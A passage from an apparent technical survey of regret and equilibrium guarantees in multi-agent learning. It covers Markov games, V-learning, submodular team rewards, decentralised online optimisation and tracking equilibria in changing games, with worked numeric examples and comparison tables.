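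Dagan and colleagues proved that the constant must sometimes be exponential in d. With two players and a step size of order 1/d, each player's regret is at most of order d ln d. With three players, for any fixed step size up to an absolute constant, there is a game in which one player's regret is at least 2^(cd) once T is large enough, where c is a positive constant. For N players, the lower bound is 2^(cNd). Unless the step size is exponentially small, regret in such a game grows linearly in T.

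The construction by Dagan and colleagues relies on forecasts that come too late. Suppose a player's payoffs oscillate slightly, advancing by an angle ω per round. The oscillation changes the growth of regret in proportion to 1/2 − cos ω. If a full cycle takes more than six rounds, cos ω exceeds 1/2, the forecast works, and the oscillation lowers regret. In a faster cycle, the forecast is out of step and regret rises every round. A small step size produces only slow cycles, so Dagan and colleagues chain together blocks of eight actions, each oscillating twice as fast as the one before. Ten doublings take about 80 actions and speed up the cycle by a factor of about 1,000. The chain ends in a cycle of four rounds, which causes regret for the third player, who watches the other two.

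This lower bound does not contradict the logarithmic bound in the table, because that bound uses a step size that shrinks like 1/log T.

Ha and Luo avoid the exponential constant by changing only the step size. Each player starts with step size 1/β, where β = 128√N, and after each round sets it to

1 / √( β² + (R/Λ)² ), with Λ = 16(1 + ln d),

where R is the player's soft regret so far. Soft regret compares the player with a smoothed mixture of its actions instead of the single best one. When R is far from zero in either direction, the player slows down. With four players and two actions, for example, β is 256, and a soft regret of −10,000 reduces the step size from 1/256 to 1/449. A player that is doing much better than its benchmark can afford to learn more slowly, and this makes the game more predictable for everyone else. Replacing soft regret with ordinary regret would ruin the rule.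 The small probabilities that it still gives to bad actions would raise the regret, which would reduce the step size and keep those probabilities from shrinking.

When all N players use the rule, each player's regret is at most 5120√N · ln d, where d is the number of actions. If the others abandon the rule, a player who keeps using it still has a regret bound of order √(T ln d) over T rounds. For ten players with two actions each, the first bound is about 11,200, and ordinary Hedge's bound of 2√(T ln d) is lower until T reaches about 45 million. A lone player whose payoffs never change has regret of order ln d, so having several players increases the regret by a factor of at most order √N.

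All these results concern static regret. They imply that the average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, but a player with constant static regret can still have linear dynamic regret. Suppose the two players of matching pennies repeat the cycle heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads. Neither player's static regret ever exceeds 2. But each player loses half the rounds and could have raised its payoff by 2 in each of them by playing the other side, so its dynamic regret is T.

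### Markov games and the weights on states

An agent in a Markov game can run a separate learner in each state and give it the expected return of each action from that state on. The agent's regret against a fixed policy π′ then weights each learner's regret by the probability that π′ would reach that state against the others' current policies. As with the slowly adapting partner, these weights change over time. In the corridor, if π′ goes at step 1, the corridor is clear at step 2 with probability 1 − q, so when robot 2 raises q from 0.2 to 0.8, the weight on the clear-corridor state falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

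Erez and colleagues treat the problem in each state as regret with changing, unknown weights. Their learners use optimistic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that measures distance by a divergence between distributions. In the proof for gradient descent with a fixed benchmark, each round's second distance cancels the next round's first. Here the two distances have different weights, and the remainder in each episode is the change in the weight times the distance, divided by η. The extra regret is therefore at most

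(largest distance) / η × (total change in the weights).

The sum-of-changes inequality bounds the last factor, because the weights change only when the other agents change their policies. The weights' total change is at most H² times the path length of those policies.

To keep the largest distance finite, every action must have probability at least γ. The distance is then at most of order 1/γ, and the forced exploration adds regret of order γT.

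Erez and colleagues show with an example why a learner with a long memory can fail. For the first T/3 episodes, the process never reaches a certain state, where action a would lose 1 and action b would lose nothing. After that, the process reaches this state in every episode, and the two losses swap. A rule that ranks actions by their total past losses still prefers b until episode 2T/3, so its regret is at least T/6. Hedge with a fixed step size is such a rule, and it still fails if it counts the last episode twice. The example imposes the change from outside, so it does not prove that agents in self-play would cause one.

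The proof also needs a bound on the agents' path length, which it gets using swap regret. Swap regret compares the learner with the best rule of the form "whenever I chose a, choose φ(a) instead", with a separate rule for each state. Suppose that in odd rounds action A earns 1 and actions B and C earn 0, while in even rounds A earns 0, B earns 0.5 and C earns 1. A player who chooses A in odd rounds and B in even rounds averages 0.75. The best fixed action averages 0.5, so the player's static regret is negative. Replacing every B with C would have raised the player's average to 1, so its swap regret is 0.25 per round.

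Swap regret can never be negative, because φ may leave every action unchanged. The argument that bounded total movement in zero-sum games therefore works in every game if one uses swap regret. For a fixed step size of order 1/(H²N√(SA)), the squared movements of all agents add up to at most 768·N·S·A³·ln(1/γ). If the squares of T numbers add up to K, the numbers add up to at most √(KT). The path length is therefore of order √T, and the regret of order √T/γ + γT. Setting γ to order T^(−1/4) gives each agent a swap regret of order

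N H³ √S A² T^(3/4),

up to logarithmic factors, when each agent learns the exact return of every action in every state. This implies the same bound on static regret against Markov policies, and a random draw from the T joint policies is close to a correlated equilibrium.

If the agents don't know the model and see only their own paths through the game, they can play each policy for a block of episodes and estimate the returns. This raises the regret to order T^(8/9) and requires every state to be reached with at least some minimum probability, whatever the agents do. If each agent has its own state and the others affect only its rewards, the weights never change, the path length drops out of the bound, and the swap regret is of order log T. The agents' influence on one another's transitions accounts for the difference between log T and T^(3/4) in these bounds. Only the log T bound excludes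 such influence, contrary to the description by Yorulmaz and colleagues.

The constants in the T^(3/4) bound are so large that, for two agents with S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, the bound does not fall below the trivial loss of 10 per episode until T is about 10³⁴.

### Slower learning at earlier steps

Yorulmaz and colleagues bound regret against all policies, including those with memory, by treating the weights differently. The probability of reaching a state depends only on what agents do at earlier steps, so their method has all agents learn slowly at the first steps and quickly at the last ones. At step h the learning rate is of order T^(−α), with α = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1). They also smooth the entropy that measures distance, which keeps distances of order ln A without a minimum probability for each action.

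With two steps, the learning rates are T^(−4/7) at step 1 and T^(−1/7) at step 2, or about 0.0004 and 0.14 for a million episodes. Three terms then have the same order:

- Starting cost at step 1: one over the learning rate, which is T^(4/7).
- Changing weights at step 2: the weights change by order T^(−4/7) per episode, or T^(3/7) in total. Dividing by the learning rate T^(−1/7) gives T^(4/7).
- Wrong forecasts at step 2: returns change by order T^(−1/7) per episode, and the learning rate times the squared error, summed over T episodes, is T^(−3/7) × T = T^(4/7).

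With H steps per episode, the regret is of order T^((3H−2)/(3H+1)). For three steps this is T^(7/10), which is better than T^(3/4), but for ten steps it is T^(28/31). With ten steps, reducing the average regret to a tenth takes about 20 billion times as many episodes.

| Source and setting | What an agent sees | Benchmark | Order in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erez and colleagues, others affect rewards only | Exact returns | Swaps in each state | log T |
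| Erez and colleagues, general Markov game | Exact returns | Swaps in each state | T^(3/4) |
| Erez and colleagues, unknown model | Its own path | Swaps in each state | T^(8/9) |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues | Exact returns | Any policy, with or without memory | T^((3H−2)/(3H+1)) |

The same paper applies the method to discounted games without a fixed end, which one can cut off after L steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, cutting off after 51 steps changes an agent's total by at most 0.05, and after 73 steps by at most 0.005. Reaching an average regret of ε takes on the order of (C/ε)^(L+1/3) episodes, where C depends on the game's size and L. Because L grows with log(1/ε), the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but slower than exponentially.

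Much faster rates are possible if the goal is an equilibrium and the regret during learning does not matter. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduces the gap to a coarse correlated equilibrium from order (log T)⁵/T to order (log T)/T. For a million iterations, ignoring constants, this is a drop from 0.5 to 0.000014. Each agent runs an optimistic rule in every state and learns more slowly when its regret is very negative, much as in Ha and Luo's method. The agents learn from running estimates of the states' values, which change more smoothly than the returns of the current policies. The guarantee holds for a final policy in which, at each step, the agents share a random draw of an earlier iteration and play what they played then. It does not bound the regret of the policies played during learning.

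### Potential games

A Markov potential game has a single function Φ of the joint policy such that, whenever one agent changes its policy alone, Φ changes by exactly as much as that agent's value. Any change that improves one agent's value while the others' policies stay fixed therefore also raises Φ. One step of the corridor game, starting from a clear corridor, is a potential game. Φ can be 0 when both robots go, 0.4 when exactly one goes, and −0.2 when both wait. If robot 2 waits, robot 1 gains 0.6 by going instead of waiting, and Φ rises from −0.2 to 0.4.

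Suppose all agents follow the exact gradient of their own values with the same small step size η. Their combined update in each episode is then a gradient step on Φ, which raises Φ by at least the squared distance moved divided by 2η. Since Φ can rise by at most R in total, the squared distances over all episodes add up to at most 2ηR.

For a gradient rule, a short move also means that there was little to gain. If some other policy were much better, the gradient would have pushed the agent towards it. An agent's possible gain from deviating is therefore at most a constant times the distance moved, divided by η, where the constant depends on how hard the states are to reach. Summing over T episodes gives

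dynamic equilibrium regret ≤ (c/η) · √(T · 2ηR) = c√(2RT/η),

which is of order √T. Unlike the bounds in the previous subsections, this one compares each episode's policy with the best response in that episode.

Few Markov games are known to have an exact potential function. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that every finite Markov game has an approximate one. When one agent alone changes its policy, this function changes by the same amount as that agent's value, up to an error α. They bound the policies' path length by the changes in this function, then use that length to bound Nash regret, which is dynamic equilibrium regret divided by T.

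At a maximiser of the approximate potential, an agent may still gain up to α by deviating. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of α per episode, or αT over T episodes, which is linear in T for a fixed game. α can be small when many agents share resources. In Markov congestion games, each step is a potential game and the next state depends on how many agents use each resource. There, an upper bound on α is proportional to the numbers of states and resources and inversely proportional to the number of agents, N.

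### When every episode comes close to equilibrium

A guarantee about average play becomes a bound on dynamic regret if the policies in individual episodes also approach equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence. If no agent can gain more than Ct^(−a) by deviating in episode t, with a between 0 and 1, the dynamic equilibrium regret over T episodes is at most CT^(1−a)/(1 − a). For C = 1, a = 1/2 and a million episodes, the bound is 2,000, or 0.002 per episode. For a = 1/10, it is 0.28 per episode.

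Limited movement alone doesn't guarantee low dynamic regret. In matching pennies, ordinary Hedge players with step size η = 1/√T shift at most 1/(2√T) of probability per round, so each player's squared shifts add up to at most 1/4 over T rounds. Their dynamic regret still grows linearly in T, because the gain from deviating is of the order of the movement divided by η, which is constant here. The gain can also be large when Hedge barely moves, if the better action has a probability of, say, one in a million.

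With optimistic forecasts, the step size can stay fixed as T grows. Take the same two players and let a and b again be their probabilities of heads minus those of tails. Under ordinary Hedge, the quantity L, which is zero only at the equilibrium, never falls. Under Optimistic Hedge, it falls in each round by about

½η² [ a²(1 − b²) + b²(1 − a²) ],

so the players spiral inwards. Averaging over each circuit, one finds that their two dynamic regrets add up to about 2.8/η² over an unlimited number of rounds. For η = 0.1, this is about 280, whereas the ordinary Hedge players lose 11,500 in 10,000 rounds. For η = 0.01, it is about 28,000, and after 10,000 rounds player 1's highest probability of heads in a circuit has only fallen from 0.88 to about 0.80. A small step size protects static regret in a changing environment but delays convergence here.

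In two-player zero-sum games more generally, Dagan and colleagues note that optimistic methods converge in the last iterate when the equilibrium is unique, though not necessarily quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues bound each player's dynamic regret at order √T without needing a unique equilibrium. Their bound can be proved from the same two facts as the bound for potential games, namely that the total squared movement is bounded and that a player whose gradient rule moves only a short distance has little to gain by deviating.

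Wei, Lee, Zhang and Luo extended last-iterate convergence to discounted two-player zero-sum Markov games in 2021. Each player runs an optimistic gradient rule in every state, while a separate estimate of each state's value changes more and more slowly, so the game in each state stays nearly fixed. The squared distance between the players' policies and the set of Nash equilibria is at most a constant divided by t. The possible gain from deviating is at most proportional to the distance, so it falls at least as fast as 1/√t, and dynamic regret is at most of order √T. The constant depends on the game and can be very large.

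No comparable result covers all general-sum games. If independent agents always had sublinear dynamic equilibrium regret, at least one episode's joint policy would have a gap no larger than the average, making it an approximate Nash equilibrium. An efficient learning rule with a fast enough rate would then solve the hard problem of finding a Nash equilibrium.

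## How the number of agents enters: joint actions, team rewards and communication

Most of the self-play bounds assume that each agent sees the exact return of every action. When agents must estimate returns from sampled play, a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every combination of the agents' actions needs exponentially many estimates in the number of agents N. Some newer methods avoid this growth because each agent estimates only what concerns its own actions.

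### Estimating every joint action

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. If one program controls all ten and they share a reward, the program is a single learner with 9,765,625 actions, and its regret bound √(SAH³T) contains the factor √9,765,625 = 3,125. For a single agent with five actions, the factor is √5, or about 2.2.

The table uses S = 10 and H = 10 and omits constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the bound falls below the trivial loss of 10 per episode.

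| Agents, five actions each | Joint actions | Factor under the square root | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 56 | 312,500 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 3,125 | 977 million |
| 20 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 9.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ |

An equilibrium learner that models the whole game has the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues analyse the simplest such method. It draws about H³/ε² next states from a simulator for every state, step and joint action, builds an estimated game from the observed frequencies, and computes an equilibrium of that game. This takes SH⁴/ε² samples times the number of joint actions, or about 10¹² for ten agents with S = H = 10 and ε = 1. Researchers call this growth with the number of agents the curse of multi-agency.

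A coarse correlated equilibrium requires less information. To check that nobody gains by deviating alone, each agent only has to compare its own five actions against what the others play. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* for one-step games with bandit feedback. Describing such a game takes about A^N numbers, but their method reduces the agents' total gain from deviating to order √(A/T), times a polynomial in N. Their general bound is not tight for Markov games.

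### V-learning step by step

For Markov games, *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the dependence on the product of all action-set sizes with a dependence on the size of the largest set. Multi-agent versions of Q-learning estimate the return of every joint action in every state, whereas V-learning keeps one value per state and step and uses a bandit algorithm to choose the action. Each agent runs its own copy and needs to see only the states, its own actions and its own rewards.

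For every state and step h, the agent stores a value estimate V, a visit count and a bandit algorithm over its own actions. V starts at H + 1 − h, the most the agent could still earn. On each visit, the agent does the following:

1. It draws an action from the bandit algorithm's current probabilities and observes its reward r and the next state.
2. It raises the visit count to t and sets the weight αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t).
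3. It replaces V with (1 − αₜ)V + αₜ(r + V′ + βₜ), capped at H + 1 − h. Here V′ is the estimate for the next state, and βₜ is a bonus of order √(H³A/t).
4. It reports a loss of (H − r − V′)/H for the chosen action to the bandit algorithm, which adjusts its probabilities.

The weight αₜ favours recent visits because older ones used less accurate estimates V′. With H = 10, the hundredth visit has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in a plain average.

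In the corridor game, if both robots go in the first step of the first episode, Robot 1 earns 0 and the corridor jams. The estimated value of a jammed corridor is still 1, so the reported loss is (2 − 0 − 1)/2 = 0.5. After many visits to the jammed corridor, the estimate approaches the true value of 0, and the loss for causing a jam approaches 1.

The other robot's learning keeps changing these losses, so the bandit algorithm must have a regret bound that holds however the losses change. Such bounds depend on the agent's own A actions, so the product of the agents' action counts no longer appears.

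The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose the estimates at the next step are at least as high as what a best response could earn from there. The bandit algorithm guarantees that no single action would have beaten the actions it chose by more than order √(H³A/t), averaged with the same weights as V. The bonus covers that difference, so V is also at least as high as the best response's value at the current step. An agent's gain from deviating is then at most the gap between V and the agent's actual value, and this gap is a sum of bonuses.

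For one state with n visits, the bonuses add up to order √(H³An). Over S states that share T visits, the sum is at most of order √(SAH³T), and over H steps it is √(SAH⁵T). Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives

T of order H⁵SA/ε² episodes.

The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm. The next table compares this with an earlier method and with a lower bound for any method, again for S = H = 10, A = 5 and ε = 1.

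| Method or bound | Order of episodes | N = 2 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | H³SA/ε² | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| V-learning | H⁵SA/ε² | 5 million | 5 million |
| Earlier model-based method | H⁴S²/ε² × joint actions | 25 million | 9.8 × 10¹² |

When there are few agents, a model-based method can have a better bound than V-learning. In two-player zero-sum games where both players have A actions, a model-based method needs on the order of H³SA²/ε² episodes, which is 250,000 here. V-learning's bound is smaller only if A exceeds H².

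### An equilibrium at the end, but no regret bound on the way

V-learning's guarantee applies to a policy that the agents assemble after training. To run it, they draw one of the T training episodes at random. At each step, they look up the earlier visits to the current state, draw one with probabilities given by the weights αₜ, and play the action probabilities they used on that visit. They then use the episode of that visit as the starting point for the next step. The resulting policy is a nested mixture that depends on the earlier draws, so it is not Markov.

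For a coarse correlated equilibrium, all agents must make the same random draws, so they need to share a random seed before they start. They must also store their training history, which Jin and colleagues put at up to HSAT numbers per agent. In the example above, that is 2.5 billion numbers each, more than the 977 million entries in a full table of joint action probabilities for ten agents. For twenty agents, the table would have about 10¹⁶ entries, far more than the stored history. In two-player zero-sum games, a variant whose value estimates never rise produces a Markov policy, but the players must exchange some information at the end of training.

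The quantity √(SAH⁵T), which resembles a regret bound, sums the gains from deviating against T mixture policies that the agents never played during training. Jin and colleagues do not bound the regret of the policies the agents did play, so V-learning gives no limit on static regret or dynamic equilibrium regret during learning.

*Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret over the course of learning. Its method assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known functions. In each round, it computes an equilibrium of its current model, and the regret of these equilibria is of order d√(H³T). To collect data, the method lets one agent at a time play a best response while the others follow the equilibrium. The regret does not cover these exploratory episodes, which add a factor of N to the data requirement. In a game with no special structure,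 d must also include a weight for every transition, so it grows with the product of the agents' numbers of actions.

### Robust Markov games

In a robust Markov game, each agent scores a joint policy by its worst-case return over all transition rules close to a nominal one. The corridor robots might need a policy that still works if jams are somewhat more likely than estimated. A radius σ limits how much probability these rules can move between next states, relative to the nominal rule.

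Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, allow very large state spaces by assuming that, after averaging over the other agents' actions, each agent's rewards and nominal transitions are linear in d known features of the state and its own action. Their regret is of order dAH²√T. In a small tabular game, d = SA, so the bound becomes SA²H²√T. A tabular method in their comparison has regret of order √(min{1/σ, H} · HST · number of joint actions).

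With S = H = 10, A = 5 and σ at most 0.1, the first bound is 25,000√T for any number of agents. The second is about 8,800√T for seven agents and 99,000√T for ten. The first bound, which does not contain the product, is therefore smaller only with nine or more agents.

The two methods also solve different problems. Gai and Shi average over the other agents' actions before applying the worst case, while the rival method applies a worst case to each joint action separately. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) removes the dependence on the product of the agents' action counts for the separate version too. Its method needs SAH⁵D⁴/ε⁴ samples from a simulator, where D is the smaller of H and 1/σ for the agent with the smallest radius. Unlike V-learning, it returns a Markov policy. However, halving the error takes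 16 times as many samples, compared with four times as many at a 1/ε² rate. Wang's result concerns the final policy and does not bound regret.

### Teams whose contributions overlap

Cooperation can make learning with many agents easier if the team reward has a suitable structure. Chen, Qian and colleagues (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, 2026) study rewards with diminishing returns. A reward is submodular if adding an agent to a team never raises the reward by more than adding it to a subset of that team. An example is the number of distinct objects that a group of drones can see, where each drone has its own position and moves independently of the others.

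Finding the best joint policy is NP-hard even for a single step. The greedy method instead optimises drone 1 alone, then drone 2 for what it adds to drone 1, and so on. It achieves at least half of the optimum. The proof adds the optimal team's actions to the greedy team's. Because of diminishing returns, drone i's optimal action adds no more to the full greedy team than it would have added when the greedy method chose for drone i, and the greedy choice added at least that much. Together, the optimal actions therefore add at most the greedy team's own reward.

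The factor of one half can be exact. Suppose drone 1 can watch field X or field Y, drone 2 can watch only X, and each field has ten objects. If drone 1 picks X, drone 2 adds nothing, and the team sees ten objects instead of twenty.

When the transitions are unknown, their learning algorithm has regret of order

H²NS√(AT) + S²AH³N² log T

against half of the optimal reward. The first term is linear in N because the algorithm learns N separate transition models instead of one joint model. However, for ten agents with S = H = 10 and A = 5, and without constants, the second term is larger until T reaches about 2.3 billion. Before that, the bound grows with N². Sublinear regret on this measure also permits the team to lose half of the best possible reward in every episode. The result does not cover the corridor, where one robot's action can block the other's path.

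### Teams whose members come and go

In *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) bound the dynamic regret of teams with submodular rewards whose membership changes. The algorithm they analyse stores all agents' action probabilities in one vector. After each round, it estimates how much each available action would have added to the team's reward, uses these estimates to take a gradient step, and returns the vector to the set of valid probabilities. When agents join or leave, it projects the vector onto the new team's set.

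The analysis follows the single-learner derivation for gradient descent, with half the best team reward of each round as the benchmark. It gives dynamic regret of at most

½√( D(D + 2P) · T(G² + s²) ),

where P is the path length of the best probabilities, G bounds the gradient and s² bounds the variance of its estimates. The diameter D of the decision set carries the team size, since each agent's probabilities can move by at most √2 and hence D ≤ √(2N) for a largest team of N. The gradient also has one coordinate for each agent and action. If the team's reward is between 0 and 1, G² and s² are each at most NA, and the bound for P = 0 is N√(AT).

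For ten agents, five actions and a million rounds, this is 0.022 per round. Each arrival or departure can add 1 to the path length P, even if nobody else's best action changes. With one change every 10,000 rounds, P is 100 and the bound is 0.15. With one every 100 rounds, P is 10,000 and the bound is 1.5. That bound gives no information, because the benchmark is half the best reward and so the loss can't exceed 0.5.

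The benchmark takes the best one-round reward in the states the learner reached, so it does not count better states that other actions would have led to. Liu, Yang and colleagues also tested neural policies, which the theorem does not cover. They trained one of these with up to 12 agents and then used it with up to 48.

### One objective shared over a network

In distributed online optimisation, N agents try to minimise the sum of their loss functions. In round t, agent j observes only its own function fⱼ,ₜ, and it can exchange messages only with its neighbours. Its regret measures how well its own decisions would have done on the whole sum. No agent's decision changes another's loss function, so the agents don't face the difficulty of a moving opponent. The extra regret comes from disagreement between agents with different information.

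Agents reduce disagreement by repeatedly averaging their estimates with their neighbours'. Let σ₂ be the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averaging weights. The spectral gap, 1 − σ₂, measures how well the network is connected. If every agent averages with all the others, the gap is 1. On a ring where each agent gives half the weight to its own estimate and a quarter to each neighbour's, the gap is sin²(π/N), which shrinks like 1/N².

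The best possible static regret for convex losses is of order N√T/(1 − σ₂)^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. *Decentralized Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Feedback Delays* (2026) proves the lower bound, which has an additional term N√(dT) if feedback arrives d rounds late. *Optimal Regret for Communication-Efficient Decentralized Online Learning* (2026) matches the lower bound for the case without delays, even when agents compress their messages, though with an extra factor for the compression. The best earlier bound with compression contained 1/(1 − σ₂) instead of its fourth root.

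The network factor comes from delay, as on a ring of N agents, where information from the far side takes about N rounds to arrive. *Decentralized Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2026) uses such a ring to reduce the problem to that of a single learner with about T/N rounds, in which each mistake counts about N² times. The paper does this for strongly curved losses, but the same calculation for general convex losses gives N²√(T/N) = N√N · √T. The factor √N is the fourth root of the ring's inverse spectral gap, up to a constant.

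These results use a fixed benchmark, whereas *Projection-Free Bandit Online Optimization for Multi-Agent Systems with Dynamic Regret* (Jiang, Liu and Feng, 2026) compares each agent with the best decision in each round. Each agent observes only the loss of the decision it tried. It randomly perturbs its decision slightly, estimates the gradient from the change in loss, smooths the estimate and combines it with its neighbours' running totals. It then minimises a linear function over the allowed set and moves part of the way towards the minimiser, which avoids a computationally demanding projection.

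In the analysis, an agent's running total differs from the network average by at most √N/(1 − σ₂) times the largest gradient estimate. The next table lists this factor beside the one in the best static bound.

| Network | 1/(1 − σ₂) | Factor in the best static bound | √N/(1 − σ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, all connected | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 10 agents on a ring | 10.5 | 1.8 | 33 |
| 100 agents, all connected | 1 | 1 | 10 |
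| 100 agents on a ring | 1,010 | 5.6 | 10,100 |

When the network is poorly connected, the agents must take smaller steps to keep their decisions close together, which slows learning. The stated dynamic regret is of order T^(9/10)(1 + √Q) + T^(7/10), where Q is the sum of the squared changes in the gradients from round to round. It is sublinear only if Q grows more slowly than T^(1/5). The constants hide the network factor, which multiplies a term of order T^(17/20) under the step size that the paper's disagreement lemma requires. On a ring of ten agents, that term is larger than T^(9/10) until T reaches about 10³⁰, ignoring other constants.

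The proof of the dynamic bound also wrongly replaces the moving benchmark with the best fixed decision, although a moving benchmark can do much better. The stated bound fails for a slowly drifting loss. Let every agent's loss be gₜw, with w between −1 and 1, and let gₜ fall steadily from 1 to −1 over the T rounds. Then Q is only about 4/T. The best decision is −1 in the first half and 1 in the second, for a total loss of −T/2 per agent. The algorithm follows the sum of all past gradients, which stays positive until the end, so it keeps w at or near −1 for most of the run. Its gains in the first half and losses in the second cancel, so its dynamic regret is about T/2 per agent on any connected network.

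## Tracking an equilibrium when the game itself changes

In most results so far, the game's rewards and transitions stayed fixed and only the agents' policies changed. A game can also change for outside reasons, as when roadworks alter travel times for a navigation app's drivers. An equilibrium learned last week may then no longer be one. Jiang and colleagues study this problem with bandit feedback. They measure play by dynamic equilibrium regret, the sum over episodes of the most any agent could gain by deviating alone. The variation budget Δ adds up all changes in average rewards and transition probabilities.

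### Learn, commit, relearn

If the agents know Δ, they can track the equilibrium by running a learning algorithm until it returns an ε-approximate equilibrium, playing that equilibrium for T₁ episodes, then discarding it and starting again.

Suppose a one-step game has payoffs between 0 and 1, and learning an ε-approximate equilibrium takes c/ε² episodes. For a coarse correlated equilibrium with A actions per agent, c equals A up to logarithmic factors, because each agent can run a bandit algorithm over its own actions and the agents' average joint play is an approximate equilibrium. The regret has three sources.

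- Learning: an agent may lose up to 1 in each learning episode, and there are about T/T₁ cycles. The total is Tc/(ε²T₁).
- Equilibrium error: the learned policy is wrong by up to ε, which costs Tε.
- Staleness: if the game has changed by v since the agents learned the policy, every policy's value has changed by at most v, so the gain from deviating has grown by at most 2v. Over all cycles this costs at most 2T₁Δ.

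Ignoring constants, the learning and staleness costs are equal at T₁ = √(cT/Δ)/ε, where each is √(cΔT)/ε. Setting that equal to Tε gives ε = (cΔ/T)^(1/4) and

regret of order (cΔ)^(1/4) T^(3/4).

A single learner with A actions and the same budget Δ can achieve dynamic regret of order (AΔ)^(1/3)T^(2/3). The table uses A = 10 and Δ = 1 and omits constants.

| | T = 10⁶ | T = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ε | 0.056 | 0.018 |
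| Learning episodes per cycle | 3,160 | 31,600 |
| Episodes of play per cycle, T₁ | 56,200 | 1,780,000 |
| Regret per episode, game | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| Regret per episode, one learner | 0.022 | 0.0046 |
| Ratio | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The ratio, (T/(AΔ))^(1/12), doesn't depend on the number of agents but grows without limit as T grows. With the constant of 13 in Jiang and colleagues' bound, the two figures for the game become 0.73 and 0.23.

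The single learner does better because it learns and collects reward in the same episodes. A restarted bandit algorithm loses only about the square root of the block length in each block, whereas the cycle above incurs the full loss in every learning episode and then ignores the rewards from the long stretch of play. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) analyses a single learner that sees its reward in only B of the T rounds, and reaches a near-optimal regret of order (AΔ)^(1/3)T/B^(1/3). For T = 10⁶, the cycle uses about 56,200 episodes for learning. With B = 56,200, this formula gives 0.056 per round, the same as for the game. So a single learner would also have the exponent 3/4 if it looked at its rewards only during the learning phases.

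Such phases are harder to avoid in a game. When a group of bandit algorithms finds an equilibrium, it is the average of their play that forms the equilibrium, and their play in any one episode can be far from it, as with the two Hedge players in matching pennies.

### Why testing costs more in a game

If the agents don't know Δ, they have to detect when their policies are no longer an equilibrium. A single learner can detect a change with little regret. To check that an option that used to be worse by D has not become the best, it tries the option about 1/D² times. Each try adds D to its regret, so the test adds about 1/D.

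Jiang and colleagues show with a two-player example that the same test can incur 1/D² regret in a game. The shared payoffs below have the property their example relies on.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays b | 0 | 0.1 |

The pair (b, b) is an equilibrium, since either player would get 0 by deviating alone. To check that a has not become a better reply for player 1, the players must try (a, b) about 100 times, because the gap to detect is 0.1. At (a, b), player 2 could raise the payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to a, so each try has a regret of 1 instead of 0.1. The total regret of the test is then 100 instead of 10. With a gap of 0.01, it would be 10,000 instead of 100.

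Because of this difference, the standard testing schedule no longer works. For one learner with A options and L abrupt changes over T episodes, tests that start at random with probability proportional to the gap add regret of order √(ALT), which is optimal. If each test episode can add regret of 1, the same schedule adds regret of order T√L, which is no better than not learning at all. For ten options, one change and a million episodes, the two figures are about 3,200 and 1,000,000.

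Two other single-learner methods also fail. MASTER occasionally restarts a copy of the learning algorithm and compares its rewards with earlier ones. But a game can have several equilibria, and a fresh run may settle on a different one even if the game hasn't changed. In the corridor, one run may end with robot 1 always going and the next with robot 2 always going, which lowers robot 1's reward from 2 to 0.8.

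The other method lets a bandit algorithm choose among restart frequencies by the total reward each one earns. This works when the benchmark doesn't depend on what the learner does. In a game, an agent's benchmark is its best response to the others' current policies, so it changes with the joint policy, and a higher reward does not mean a smaller gain from deviating. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma earn the most in total when they both cooperate, but each could then gain by defecting. Jiang and colleagues see no obvious obstacle in games to methods that forget old data, but these methods are hard to run without knowing how fast to forget.

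### Testing at several scales

Their own solution directly tests whether the joint policy π is an ε-equilibrium. The agents first play π for about 1/ε² episodes to estimate each agent's value. Each agent then takes a turn running an ordinary single-agent learning algorithm to find a good reply while the others keep playing π. The agent plays this reply, with the others still playing π, for about another 1/ε² episodes to estimate its value. The test passes if no agent's estimated gain over π exceeds 3ε/2.

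Each of the three steps has an error of at most ε/6, so the estimated gap is off by at most ε/2. A policy with a true gap above 2ε therefore has an estimated gap above 3ε/2 and fails, while an ε-equilibrium has an estimated gap of at most 3ε/2 and passes. A policy with a true gap between ε and 2ε may pass or fail. Testing a correlated equilibrium takes A times as many episodes, because the deviating agent's best reply also depends on the action recommended to it.

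The full algorithm runs in blocks of length 2ⁿ, each twice as long as the last. In each block, the agents first learn an equilibrium with accuracy 2^(−n/4). For the rest of the block, they play it and start tests at random, with short tests for large gaps and long tests for small ones. A test for gap D lasts about c₂/D² episodes, where c₂ scales the number of episodes testing needs, and it begins with probability 1/(D·2^(n/2)) at each possible starting point. If a short test comes due during a long one, the long one pauses. If any test fails, all agents restart with the shortest block.

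For a block of about a million episodes (n = 20) and c₂ = 1, this works out as follows, again without constants.

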